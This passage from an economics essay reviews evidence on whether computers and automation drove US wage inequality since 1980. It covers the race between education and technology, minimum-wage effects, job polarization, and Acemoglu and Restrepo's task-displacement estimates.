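David Card and John DiNardo made the best-known objection in their 2002 paper. Wage inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when the personal computer was new, and levelled off in the 1990s, as computers spread through offices and the internet arrived. They attributed much of the early rise to a falling minimum wage and other institutional changes. They also noted that the graduate pay premium grew mainly among the young, and that the pay gap between men and women narrowed in the same years. Computers favouring skilled workers would not obviously explain either trend.

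The race model offers a good explanation of the 1980s, since slower growth in the supply of graduates can raise their wage premium without any burst of new technology. The slowdown was concentrated among younger generations, which is also where the premium rose. The 1990s are harder to explain. Supply kept growing slowly, so with steady growth in demand the premium should have kept climbing quickly, but it flattened. The model can fit this only if growth in demand for graduates slowed.

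Autor, Goldin and Katz, who support the model, found the same slowdown when they updated the calculation in 2020, and described it as puzzling. The Economic Policy Institute points out that, on their figures, demand for graduates grew about 46 percent more slowly in 1999–2017 than in 1979–1999. The institute concludes that automation can't have driven the inequality of recent decades. That goes a little too far, because D measures only how far technology favours graduates over everyone else. Software that replaced graduates and clerks in equal measure would leave it unchanged. But anyone who argued in 1995 that computers were steadily tilting demand towards graduates would have expected D to grow faster as computers improved, and its growth slowed instead.

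The institute makes a more basic criticism, as does the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality*. Inferring demand from the college wage premium and the supply of graduates assumes that nothing else affects the premium, but unions, employers' power and the minimum wage might.

### Adding the minimum wage

Vogel (2023), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, tested part of that criticism by extending Katz and Murphy's regression to 2017 and adding the inflation-adjusted minimum wage. The table shows his estimates of how much technology raised graduates' relative pay each year, holding supply fixed.

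| | Estimated on 1963–1987 | Estimated on 1963–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the minimum wage | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| With the minimum wage | 2.2% | 2.1% |

When estimates leave out the minimum wage, the growth in demand for graduates due to technology seems to slow considerably once later years are included. Accounting for the minimum wage removes most of that slowdown. Inflation cut the real minimum wage by 27 percent between 1979 and 1989, which lowered the pay of less educated workers and widened the college wage premium. Later increases in the minimum wage limited the premium's growth.

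Vogel estimates that the falling minimum wage raised the college wage premium by 3.7 to 5.3 percent in the 1980s, about a third of the observed 13.4 percent increase. Slower growth in the supply of graduates than in the 1970s added 6.2 to 7.2 percent, about half of the increase.

Those are large effects for a law that directly sets the pay of few workers. Vogel explains them with a job ladder. Workers leaving unemployment start at the minimum wage, then move up by bargaining with new employers, each time starting from their current wage. A higher minimum wage therefore raises their later wages too, but only after they have had time to move up. State data fit this account. Within a year, a change in a state's minimum wage affected the premium about as much as expected from the workers it covered directly, but over longer intervals the effect was roughly three times as large. Earlier studies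 had mostly looked at the short run.

One weakness of this result is that it rests partly on 55 national observations. Another is that Autor and colleagues ran a very similar regression in 2008 and concluded that the minimum wage mattered much less. They reached that conclusion by modeling technology's trend as a cubic curve. Vogel reports that on their data the minimum wage is significant with every other shape of trend he tried, up to a sixth-degree polynomial. He also assumes that raising the minimum wage doesn't make jobs harder to find. The state evidence is more convincing than the national series, but the published version, Vogel (2025), *The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage*, is more restrained than the draft. In its abstract, Vogel gives the minimum wage "a role" in the premium, where the draft had called that role central.

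If he is broadly right, technology favoured graduates at about the same rate for half a century. There would then be no missing computer boom to explain, and much less reason to treat computers as what changed in 1980.

### Inequality among people with the same degree

The college premium is only one part of inequality, and after 2000 the two stopped moving together. The Economic Policy Institute compared the premium with the 95/50 gap, the ratio of pay at the 95th percentile to median pay. Changes are in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

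| Average yearly growth | 1979–2000 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| College premium | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 95/50 gap | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Top pay pulled away from the middle faster in the second period, though the college premium contributed almost nothing to this. The 90/50 gap also continued to widen. Katz does not dispute this. He calculates that rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the increase in wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023, and 54 percent over the whole period. He attributes most of the remainder to growing inequality among the college-educated, especially the rise of the top 1 percent. The institute says that about 60 percent of the rise in inequality occurred among people with the same education, a larger share than Katz's figures imply. On either estimate, the race between technology and education was a minor cause of rising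 inequality by the 2000s.

Defenders of the technology explanation could reply that a degree is a crude measure of skill, and that computers also raised the reward for abilities that surveys don't record. This would explain growing gaps among graduates, but it is hard to test, and some evidence goes against it. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, read the research on the computer era as suggesting that computers increased inequality by education but reduced it by cognitive ability. Katz and Murphy (1992) found that inequality within groups and the college premium rose at different times, and concluded that the two were probably separate phenomena.

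Rising demand for education explains the lower half of the wage distribution no better. If the wage gain from each extra step of schooling had kept rising, workers in the middle should have continued to pull further ahead of those at the bottom, who have less education. But the gap between the median wage and the 10th percentile had stopped growing by the late 1980s, which helped lead supporters of the technology explanation to focus on routine tasks instead of degrees.

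The Economic Policy Institute adds that graduates' real wages did not rise between 2000 and 2014. This fits poorly with the popular story that employers are competing hard for scarce talent, though the model predicts only how graduates' pay compares with other workers'.

### Why high-school pay should have risen

The model has more serious trouble explaining falling pay. Using the PCE index, Katz and Murphy found that the real weekly pay of young men with only a high-school diploma fell by about 18 percent between 1979 and 1987, while that of young male college graduates rose by about 11 percent. The model explains the widening ratio between the two groups' pay well, but it has no natural explanation for the fall in high-school graduates' pay.

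This is because the two kinds of worker need each other. If software lets an architect design twice as many houses, builders have more work and their pay also rises, though by less than the architect's. In the standard version of the model, high-school workers' wages rise whenever graduates become more productive or more numerous.

This version of the model also requires very large productivity gains for graduates. When σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and high-school workers, is above 1, relative demand for graduates grows at (σ − 1) times the growth rate of their relative productivity. If σ is 1.5, demand growth of 4 percent a year requires graduates' productivity to grow by 8 percent a year relative to that of high-school workers. Progress that fast should have made the country richer quickly. *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* (Dizikes 2020)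 reports a comparison of the model's implications with the record since 1963 by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University. The model implies productivity growth of about 2 percent a year, but actual growth was about 1.2 percent. It also implies that low-skilled workers' real wages should have grown by about 1 percent a year, but they have fallen since the 1970s.

The model could explain the fall in low-education wages if high-school workers had become less productive in absolute terms, but it is hard to see why a new machine that nobody has to use would have that effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead attribute the fall to machines taking over some of these workers' tasks outright. Vogel estimates that a higher minimum wage raises the pay of less educated workers and has no clear effect on graduates, and he argues that the minimum wage's decline helps explain a considerable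 part of the fall in low-education wages in the 1980s. On that account, technology could have widened the gap between graduates and other workers while the lower minimum wage reduced the pay of the less educated.

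## Did computers remove middle-paid jobs?

The model of a race between education and technology separates graduates from high-school workers but doesn't explain what a computer does in an office or a factory. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane thought that the phrase "skill-biased technical change" only named the link between computers and educated workers without explaining it. Their routine-task hypothesis divides each job into tasks and identifies the ones a machine can do. It became the leading technology explanation partly because it could account for two facts that the race model has trouble explaining. Many less educated workers' real pay fell, and the gap between middle and low pay stopped growing in the late 1980s.

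### What a programmer can write down

A task is routine, in this sense, if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Driving across a city every day bores most people, but it was not routine in 2003 because nobody could write down the rules for it. The same was true of reading a scrawled cheque. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had given the reason decades earlier when he observed that people know more than they can tell.

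| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, mental | Keeping accounts, connecting telephone calls | Replace workers |
| Routine, manual | Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line, moving a windscreen into place | Replace workers |
| Nonroutine, mental | Managing staff, preparing a legal argument | Make workers more productive |
| Nonroutine, manual | Driving in traffic, cleaning a hotel room | Little either way |

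The principle goes back at least to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. A machine can also take over only part of a job, as cash machines did with much of a bank teller's work, though they couldn't talk with customers. Katz points out that machine learning programs infer the rules from examples and can now take on nonroutine tasks as well. But the table is a fair guide for the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 2000s.

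### One bookkeeper, step by step

An imaginary wholesaler employs ten bookkeepers in 1970. They copy invoices into a ledger, post them to customers' accounts, add up the columns and check that the two sides balance. They also spend a few hours a week on matters no rule covers, such as a disputed bill or an expense that fits no category. Nineteenth-century office technology made this kind of work more useful but couldn't do it, so firms hired many more clerks. Accounting software does the copying, posting and adding. The wholesaler still wants more records as they become cheaper, but the software produces them. The firm keeps three bookkeepers for the disputes and odd cases, and perhaps hires an analyst to read the reports.

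Autor and colleagues put the same reasoning into an equation:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computers, measured by the amount of routine work they do, and L_N is nonroutine labour. β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The argument depends on adding L_R and C, which means that computers can replace routine workers one for one. No employer will therefore pay a worker more for an hour of arithmetic than a computer costs to do the same arithmetic. If computing becomes 10 percent cheaper, pay for routine work falls by 10 percent. Nonroutine workers gain because they have more results of routine work to use. If β is one half, the same fall in the price of computing raises their pay by about 10 percent.

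Unlike the race model, in which better tools for graduates should raise everybody's pay, this model allows a new machine to cut real wages. Since the price of computing has fallen more than a trillion-fold, the equation alone would put pay for routine work near zero. In the model, workers leave routine work before their pay falls that far, because each compares what they could earn at either kind of task and switches when the other pays better.

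The hypothesis that computers replace routine work predicts losses among middle-paid jobs. Bookkeeping paid middling wages because it took a high-school education and a good deal of care, and much the same was true of typing and running factory machines. Managing people and cleaning rooms are both hard to program, but managing pays well and cleaning pays badly. A displaced bookkeeper who would make a decent analyst moves into better-paid work, while others take jobs in shops, kitchens or care homes, where there is little to program.

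The 2003 model did not predict growth in low-paid jobs, though. It left out nonroutine manual work, and in the data that work shrank in every decade, fastest in the 1960s. Economists added the argument about low-paid jobs later.

### Tasks between 1960 and 1998

To test the idea, Autor and colleagues matched census and survey data to the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook whose examiners had visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. They converted five of those scores to scales with a 1960 average of 50. Between 1970 and 1998, routine mental work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytic work rose by 6.8 and work that involves managing and communicating rose by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The shift also took place among workers with the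 same education, so rising college attendance does not fully explain it.

Industries that relied more on routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. Where the routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960, the share of workers using a computer in 1997 was about 13 percentage points higher. However, the routine share accounts for only a tenth of the differences in computer adoption between industries.

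The economists calculated that these changes in tasks could explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. This estimate is rough because they measured routine manual work by scores for finger dexterity, which non-routine jobs such as dentistry also require, and because the handbook had limited coverage of service jobs.

### Growth at both ends

In 2006, Autor, Katz and Melissa Kearney extended the argument from tasks to whole occupations. They ranked occupations by skill and plotted how each one's share of employment had changed. In the 1980s, more skilled occupations grew faster. In the 1990s, shares grew at the top and bottom and fell in between. Low pay also caught up a little with middle pay that decade, which seemed to fit the pattern. In a 2010 report for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, Autor brought the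 finding to policymakers and described losses in both white-collar and blue-collar jobs.

Timing alone is weak evidence, since many things changed in the 1990s, so Autor and David Dorn compared places in a 2013 study. They divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and measured how much each relied on routine jobs in 1980. They used each area's industries in 1950 to isolate the part of that reliance that long predated computers. Areas with more routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their workers without degrees moved into service jobs such as food preparation, cleaning and care. Nationally, these jobs' share of the hours worked by people without degrees rose by more than half between 1980 and 2005, and their real hourly pay rose by about 11 percent. Autor and Dorn argue that people don't want to replace haircuts or restaurant meals with more manufactured goods, so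 as machines make goods cheaper, spending and workers shift to services.

The pattern also appears in Europe, outside American institutions. Goos and Manning found it in Britain in 2007 and were among the first to do so, according to an overview for BBVA OpenMind. In *Explaining job polarization* (2014), Goos, Manning and Salomons looked for it in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. They ranked 21 broad occupations by average pay and grouped them as four low-paid, nine middling and eight high-paid. The middling group's share of working hours fell by about 9 percentage points on average, while the shares of the other two groups grew. The trend was steady from year to year and did not depend on recessions.

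To find the cause, Goos and colleagues scored each occupation for how routine it was and how easily a firm could move it abroad, and compared the second score with 415 reported cases of European firms moving work abroad. The two scores have a correlation of 0.46, which makes their effects harder to separate. In a 2011 version of the paper, they concluded that routine work was the most important factor, that offshoring played some role and that changes in wage-setting institutions played little. Automation also made some products cheaper, and the extra sales saved some of the jobs. The routine scores are a weak point because they come from the American handbook, and a clerk in Lisbon may not do the same work as a clerk in Chicago.

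These results suggest that the loss of middle-paid jobs was not limited to the United States, but they cover only jobs, not pay. A review for Britain's Department for Business, Innovation and Skills found job polarization in every country it covered but little evidence of wage polarization. Pay had risen fastest in the high-ranking jobs and slowest in the low-ranking ones.

### Did the bottom really grow?

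Almost nobody disputes that middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell. EPI's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007* gives the shares of American employment, and the last row is calculated from them by subtraction.

| Occupations | 1959 | 1979 | 1989 | 1999 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-wage | 20.9% | 25.2% | 29.3% | 33.0% | 34.0% |
| Middle-wage | 65.7% | 60.6% | 56.2% | 51.4% | 48.0% |
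| Low-wage | 13.4% | 14.2% | 14.5% | 15.6% | 18.0% |

Until 1999, high-wage occupations gained nearly all of the employment share that middle-wage occupations lost. Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt call this "occupational upgrading" in the Economic Policy Institute's *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), a term that seems to fit those decades better than polarization. After 1999 the low-wage share grew, but the high-wage share almost stopped growing. Autor acknowledged in 2015, in a passage EPI quotes, that the U shape had come to look like a "downward ramp".

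Part of the earlier growth in low-paid occupations may come from the Census Bureau's 2000 redefinition of occupations, which made them look larger. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, measured this effect using a survey that coded workers under both the old and new definitions between 2000 and 2002. With the effect removed, the share of workers in the lowest-paid occupations showed no trend until 2002, rose until about 2012, and then lost most of the gain. Computers had spread through offices long before 2002, and wage inequality had been rising since the 1970s. Hunt and Nunn conclude that computers and automation cannot be the common cause of rising inequality and polarization.

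Their argument is strong on timing, but they acknowledge that the rising share of workers with degrees could hide polarization among the rest. Among workers without degrees, the group Autor and Dorn had counted, a growing proportion did end up in low-paid occupations. For these workers, middle-paid jobs did give way to worse-paid work, even though the economy as a whole had no more low-paid jobs than before.

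The slowdown at the top after 2000 poses a different problem, because better computers should have kept raising demand for analysis and management. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2013 that demand for such work had peaked around 2000 and then fallen. In their account, firms needed many skilled people to build the new computer systems but fewer to maintain them. Graduates then took less skilled jobs, pushing the people who would have held those jobs into even less skilled work or out of work. This could explain growth at the bottom after 2000 without a new wave of machines replacing clerks. Katz still lists the 2000s as a puzzle, although demand for jobs that combine analytic and social skills did rise. The mix of occupations also changed more slowly than in earlier decades.

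### Pay did not follow jobs

If technology raised pay by raising demand for certain occupations, pay in the occupations that grew should have risen relative to pay in others. Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt ranked occupations by pay, divided them into a hundred groups and compared each group's change in employment with its change in pay. Employment growth explained about 1 percent of the variation in pay growth in the 1980s and less than that in the 1990s. Between 2000 and 2007 the relationship was slightly negative.

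Service jobs saw nearly all of their pay growth in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. In the 2000s their share grew and their pay fell. Low unemployment, which raised pay generally in the late 1990s, explains this pattern better than rising demand for cleaners and waiters does. EPI also calculates that between 1979 and 2007 pay in service occupations rose by 3.9 percent and the median wage by 7.8 percent, so service pay did not catch up with the median over the whole period.

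Supporters of the routine-task hypothesis respond that displaced bookkeepers and machine operators look for low-paid work, which holds pay down there even as employment grows. Equitable Growth reports this argument as part of Autor's own review of the theory. The argument is plausible and fits the 2000s well. But it makes the theory compatible with low pay either rising, because richer households buy more services, or falling, because more workers compete to provide them. The 50/10 gap therefore can't serve as evidence for the theory, although explaining that gap was one of the reasons for adopting it.

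A more basic objection is that a worker's occupation is a poor guide to their wage. Hunt and Nunn found that 86 percent of the growth in wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within detailed occupations. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of individual pay. People earning just under the median were spread almost evenly across occupations, from the lowest-paid to the highest.

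Hunt and Nunn ranked workers by their own hourly pay. They split the 1979 workforce into four equal groups, with boundaries at $11.71, $17.05 and $25.25 in 2018 dollars, and kept those boundaries fixed for every other year. By 2018 the top group had grown from 25 to 35 percent of workers, while the bottom group had shrunk to 18 percent after reaching 30 percent in the mid-1980s. The middle two groups together lost only about 3 percentage points. Women moved up through the groups for most of the period. Men moved down in the 1980s, partly recovered between 1992 and 2003, and then changed little. Hunt and Nunn found no polarization among men in any of these phases, and among women only between 2003 and 2012.

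### Following people instead of job titles

Job losses and pay may seem unrelated partly because the mix of workers in a shrinking occupation changes. Suppose five bookkeepers earn $16 an hour and five earn $24, an average of $20. Software lowers the value of their work by 10 percent, and the five lower-paid bookkeepers leave. The other five now earn $21.60, so average pay in bookkeeping has risen 8 percent even though everyone still in the job has taken a 10 percent cut. If the five higher-paid bookkeepers had left instead, the average would have fallen 28 percent, to $14.40, although each remaining bookkeeper's pay would have fallen only 10 percent.

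Matias Cortes avoided this problem in 2016 by following individual men from the 1970s to the 2000s, using a survey of the same American families that began in 1968. The more able workers in routine jobs tended to move up into professional and managerial work, and the less able moved into manual service work. Those who stayed had slower pay growth than people who stayed in other kinds of job. Men who moved into service work took a pay cut at first, but over ten years their pay grew faster than that of the men who stayed in routine jobs. The hypothesis predicts these results. However, people choose whether to move, and those who moved may have been the ones with good jobs to go to.

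In 2020 Michael Böhm tried to estimate the price of each kind of task directly. He compared two generations of young Americans who had taken aptitude tests as teenagers. The tests predict who ends up in analytic, routine or manual work, so if the pay attached to a talent rises between the generations, the work that uses it has probably become more valuable. Among men, he found that pay for analytic and manual tasks rose relative to pay for routine tasks in the 1990s and 2000s. His method assumes that a given test score reflects about the same skill in each kind of work for both generations, which is hard to check. Still, his results agree with Cortes's, and together they answer much of the objection that job losses did not affect pay.

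Automation can also change the work within an occupation. David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that the effect on pay depends on whether automation removes the easy or the expert part of the job. Bookkeepers lost the easy part, and the harder work that remained paid better because fewer people could do it. Inventory clerks lost the expert part, so more people could do the job and it paid worse. In both cases employment and pay move in opposite directions, which would help to produce the near-zero correlation that Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt found.

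### What can this explain about median pay?

The change in the mix of jobs can't have lowered the median wage by itself. In the EPI table, 14.2 percent of workers were in low-wage occupations in 1979 and 60.6 percent were in middle-wage ones. If every low-wage job paid less than every middle-wage job, the median worker ranked about 59 percent of the way up the middle group. In 2007, with 18 percent in low-wage occupations and 48 percent in middle-wage ones, the median worker ranked 67 percent of the way up. Had pay in each job stayed the same, the median would have risen slightly. Pay in real occupations overlaps, but Hunt and Nunn found a similar pattern for men. Changes in men's occupations after 1983 moved them from the middle towards the top and hardly affected the share at the bottom.

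Computers could have held back median pay only by lowering pay within jobs, either because routine work became worth less or because displaced workers crowded into other jobs. Cortes's and Böhm's findings support the first explanation. So does one of Hunt and Nunn's calculations, though it doesn't identify a cause. It shows that if the workforce had not become older and better educated after 1979, the lowest-paid group would have grown considerably and the upper two groups would have shrunk. Workers of a given age and education were losing ground, but this was hard to see because the workforce as a whole was becoming more experienced and better educated.

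Job polarization is a poor match for the timing of changes in median pay. The share of employment in middle-wage occupations fell by about 4.5 percentage points in the 1980s and about as much in the 1990s, after smaller declines in the 1960s and 1970s. Median pay grew in the 1960s, was flat for most of the 1980s and picked up after 1996.

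## How much of the change in pay between groups can be traced to automation?

Autor, Levy and Murnane's equation contains only routine and nonroutine work, so it can't show which Americans lost pay to machines or how much they lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) is the most ambitious attempt to measure both. They compare average pay between groups of Americans, such as young men with a high-school diploma and older women with a degree. They attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in those pay differences over four decades to falling relative pay among workers who specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. The calculation leaves out pay differences inside the groups, which are a large part of inequality.

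### Two opposite effects on pay

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, making anything takes many tasks, and each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. A car company, for example, has to weld the body, paint it, plan the production schedule and sell the finished car. Automation happens when a machine becomes cheap enough to take over a task that people used to do. By contrast, improving a machine that already does a task, such as replacing a painting robot with a faster one, makes cars cheaper without taking work from anyone.

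Automating a task pushes the pay of the people who did it in two directions. Production gets cheaper and output grows, so firms need more of all the tasks that people still do, which raises pay. But the group that lost the task has to crowd into the tasks it has left, which lowers pay. In the simplest version of the model,

change in a group's pay = (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost) ÷ λ

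λ is an elasticity of substitution, like σ in the race model, but between tasks instead of kinds of worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo set it at 0.5, because extra welding is a poor substitute for painting. Dividing by 0.5 doubles both effects. If automation raises output by 3 percent, a group that loses no tasks gains 6 percent, and a group that loses 12 percent of its tasks takes a pay cut of 18 percent.

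The simplest version assumes that displaced workers never compete for anyone else's work. But a laid-off welder may well apply for warehouse jobs, which holds down pay in warehouses and softens the welder's loss. The full model includes these "ripple effects" and makes them stronger between groups that hold similar jobs or are similar in age and education.

### Counting lost tasks

Nobody records which tasks machines have taken from which workers, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it from the labour share, the share of an industry's income that goes to workers. This share falls when machines take over tasks. For each industry, they multiply the share of a group's wages earned there by the group's specialization in the industry's routine jobs and by the percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation. They then add up the results across industries.

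A hypothetical group of men in their thirties with high-school diplomas earns 40 percent of its wages in car manufacturing. Routine jobs account for 50 percent of all wages in the industry but 75 percent of this group's wages there, so the group is 1.5 times as specialized in routine work as the industry. Automation then cuts the industry's labour share by 20 percent, from $60 of every $100 of income to $48. The group's task displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 percent, or 12 percent.

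The calculation assumes that machines take over only routine tasks, and that within an industry they take over the same proportion of every group's routine tasks. If routine jobs account for half of the industry's wages and the labour share falls by a fifth, machines must have taken over 40 percent of the routine tasks. Three quarters of this group's work in the industry was routine, so it lost 30 percent of its tasks there. That is 12 percent of all its tasks, if nothing was automated in the other industries where its members work.

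Many things besides automation can lower an industry's labour share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use the part of the fall that they can predict from the industry's adoption of robots, dedicated machinery and specialized software. In their *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”* (2022), these three measures account for 45 percent of the variation across 49 industries in how much their labour shares changed from 1987 to 2016. They also repeat most of the analysis using the whole observed fall, which in effect attributes all of it to automation.

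### Pay in 500 groups

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups, one for every combination of five education levels, five age bands, five racial and ethnic categories, sex, and birth in the United States or abroad. They compared each group's task displacement with the change in its average hourly pay between 1980 and 2016. With controls for education, sex and how well each group's industries did, the regression coefficient on task displacement was −1.36. The imaginary car workers, who lost 12 percent of their tasks, would have ended up about 16 log points, or roughly 15 percent, behind a similar group that lost none.

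In the supplement, Acemoglu and Restrepo also sort the groups into fifths by displacement.

| Exposure to automation | Tasks lost | Real hourly pay, 1980–2016 | Share in work (percentage points) | Men | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 4% | +27% | 0 | 81% | 88% |
| Second | 14% | +3% | −2 | 69% | 1% |
| Third | 19% | +6% | −1 | 38% | under 1% |
| Fourth | 23% | −6% | −10 | 78% | 0% |
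| Most exposed fifth | 28% | −12% | −18 | 100% | 0% |

Many of the workers most exposed to automation also stopped working, so the fall in hourly pay understates their loss. The third fifth, which is mostly women, lost more tasks than the second but did better on pay. Women's pay was rising for other reasons, so the regressions need to control for sex.

Nearly 60 percent of the most exposed fifth had not finished high school. Winship's warning about the changing make-up of that group applies here, so part of the 12 percent fall probably reflects who was left in it. When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for changes in each group's supply of labour, displacement remained about as important. But that control accounts for the effect of the number of workers on wages, not for changes in who belongs to the group.

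Acemoglu and Restrepo found no significant link between a group's later displacement by automation and its wage growth from 1950 to 1980. If the exposed groups had already been falling behind in those decades, computers and robots could hardly be the reason. The finding doesn't rule out other changes that began around 1980 and affected the same men, such as the weakening of unions.

### Education or automation?

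A second difficulty is that the race between education and technology would produce much the same pattern as automation. In the table, almost all the least exposed workers whose wages grew substantially were graduates, while almost none of the most exposed workers were.

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested how far automation explains why the pay of college graduates grew faster than that of high-school graduates. In a regression that left out displacement by automation, the pay of groups with a college degree grew by 37 log points more, after allowing for changes in labour supply. When they added displacement, the difference fell to 4 log points. For people with postgraduate degrees, it fell from 50 to 14. On this evidence, college graduates pulled ahead mainly because machines were not taking their tasks, and much less because of general growth in demand for educated workers.

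The result depends on comparing groups with the same education but different jobs, such as male and female high-school graduates, or older and younger ones. Those comparisons are legitimate, but most of the variation in displacement is between education levels, and small errors in the displacement measure could be credited to either explanation.

An independent study, *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), gives education a larger role. It uses ratings of exposure to automation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and compares them with older measures based on labour shares, routine tasks and patents. Changes in the return to education explain about a quarter of the wage effects that would otherwise be attributed to automation. If Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates were reduced by the same proportion, a figure of 50 percent would fall to less than 40. This is only a rough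 guide because the exposure measures differ, but automation would still be a major cause.

### From relative pay to real pay

Like the college premium, the regressions only compare groups, so they can't show whether automation made anybody poorer. In the model, growth in output raises every group's pay by the same proportion, so comparing groups doesn't capture that gain.

To estimate real wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo need the full model and an assumption about how much money automation saves. They assume that machines do an automated task about 30 percent more cheaply than workers did, a figure based on industrial robots. The results are estimates of how much automation changed pay, with everything else held constant.

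On those assumptions, automation raised average real pay by about 5 percent between 1980 and 2016, or 0.1 percent a year, but lowered it for about 42 percent of workers. Real pay fell by between 8 and 9 percent for men who did not finish high school and by about 3 percent for women who did not. Displacement alone would have cut the men's pay by 15 percent, but competition for other jobs passed nearly half of that loss to other workers.

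The size of these losses depends on the assumptions. If automation cut costs by 50 percent instead of 30, male dropouts lost only 4.8 percent, and average pay rose by nearly 9 percent. If firms can swap workers for capital more easily than the baseline assumes, male dropouts lost 11.1 percent. They lost pay in every check in the supplement. But these losses are calculated from the model, and the regressions provide no direct evidence on the level of anyone's pay.

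### Jobs that paid more than the next best one

In the 2022 model, identical workers earn the same wherever they work. In reality, a worker who loses a job in a steel mill often can't find another that pays as well. Economists use the word "rent" for pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules, or employers who pay extra to keep staff loyal and careful.

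Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that firms are more likely to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a machine can do a job for $24 an hour. A factory that pays $27 for the work buys the machine and saves $3 an hour, while a worker whose next best job pays $20 loses $7. A factory that pays $21 keeps its staff because the machine would cost more. Automation therefore tends to remove a group's best jobs, and the group loses more than the model without rents would suggest.

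In this theory, the lowest-paid members of a group earn no rents, so their pay falls only because demand for the group's work has dropped. Workers further up also lose their rents, so their pay should fall by more. Pay at the very top may hold up better if machines can't do some of the best jobs.

The data roughly fit this pattern. For each extra 10 percentage points of displacement, pay between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group fell by about 16 to 18 percent. Between the 70th and 90th percentiles it fell by 25 to 30 percent, and at the 99th percentile by about as much as at the bottom. Some well-paid jobs pay extra because they are dangerous or dull, so workers lose less when they lose one. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for this using a 1977 survey of working conditions, the pattern weakened slightly.

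Acemoglu and Restrepo then looked directly for rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. They compared what each industry and occupation paid in 1980 with what similar workers earned elsewhere. They also measured how much pay workers lost when they were laid off and found a new job, which compares the same person before and after. Finally, they used quit rates, since people rarely leave a job that pays far more than they could get elsewhere. On every measure, groups exposed to automation had moved out of high-rent jobs. Estimates of how much more the lost jobs had paid than the alternative ranged from 19 to 45 percent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo settled on 35 percent.

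With rents included in the full model, "Automation and Rent Dissipation" estimates that automation explains 52 percent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980. Lower demand for the displaced groups' labour accounts for 42 percentage points of this and lost rents for the other 10. The regression coefficient is −1.9, larger than the earlier −1.36, but the two are not comparable because the new displacement measure divides by an allowance for rents, which makes each group's measured displacement smaller.

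Including rents changes the results for average pay even more. In the 2025 model, automation raised average real pay by between 0.5 and 2 percent over 36 years, because the lost rents also cancel most of the productivity gains. If that is right, automation shifted pay between groups a great deal but raised average pay very little.

The evidence is weakest on why workers moved out of good jobs, since import competition and weaker unions could also have pushed men out of well-paid industrial work. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for each group's share of manufacturing jobs and for the growth of its industries, which helps, but a factory that closed because of imports may be in the same industry as one that automated. They also assume that the rent attached to each job never changes. If weaker unions reduced the rents in the remaining jobs, this would show up as automation in the comparison of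 percentiles but not in the direct measures, which record only movement between jobs. Since both methods give similar answers, shrinking rents within jobs probably don't explain the result.

### How much the estimate moves

The 50 to 70 percent range comes from the main regressions, where "explained" means the share of the variation in wage growth across groups that is associated with displacement. Other versions of the calculation in the 2022 paper and its supplement give quite different figures.

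| Version | Share of between-group pay changes explained |
|---|---|
| Main regressions | 50–70% |
| Robots as the only measure of automation | 39% |
| Dedicated machinery as the only measure | 17% |
| Other ways of deciding which jobs machines can do | 39–70% |
| 1980–2000 only | 27% |
| 2000–2016 only | 55% |
| Full model with ripple effects | 47% |
| Full model under other assumptions | 39–54% |

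The figure for robots alone is suspiciously high. Robots work mostly in a few manufacturing industries, especially car-making, while the pay of less educated workers fell behind in much of the economy. A group's exposure to robots may partly measure how much it depended on industries that were also in trouble for other reasons. Researchers can test this better by following particular places and firms than by comparing 500 national averages.

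The split by period matters more for the question of stagnation. Losing a given share of tasks lowered a group's pay by about the same amount in both periods. But displacement explained only about a quarter of the changes in pay between groups from 1980 to 2000, which includes the decade when the college premium rose fastest, and over half from 2000 to 2016. Other causes could therefore explain more of the change in the earlier period, and Vogel's estimates for the minimum wage and the supply of graduates are fairly consistent with this. The two-period regressions use the whole fall in the labour share, so their estimates of automation's role are on the high side in both periods.

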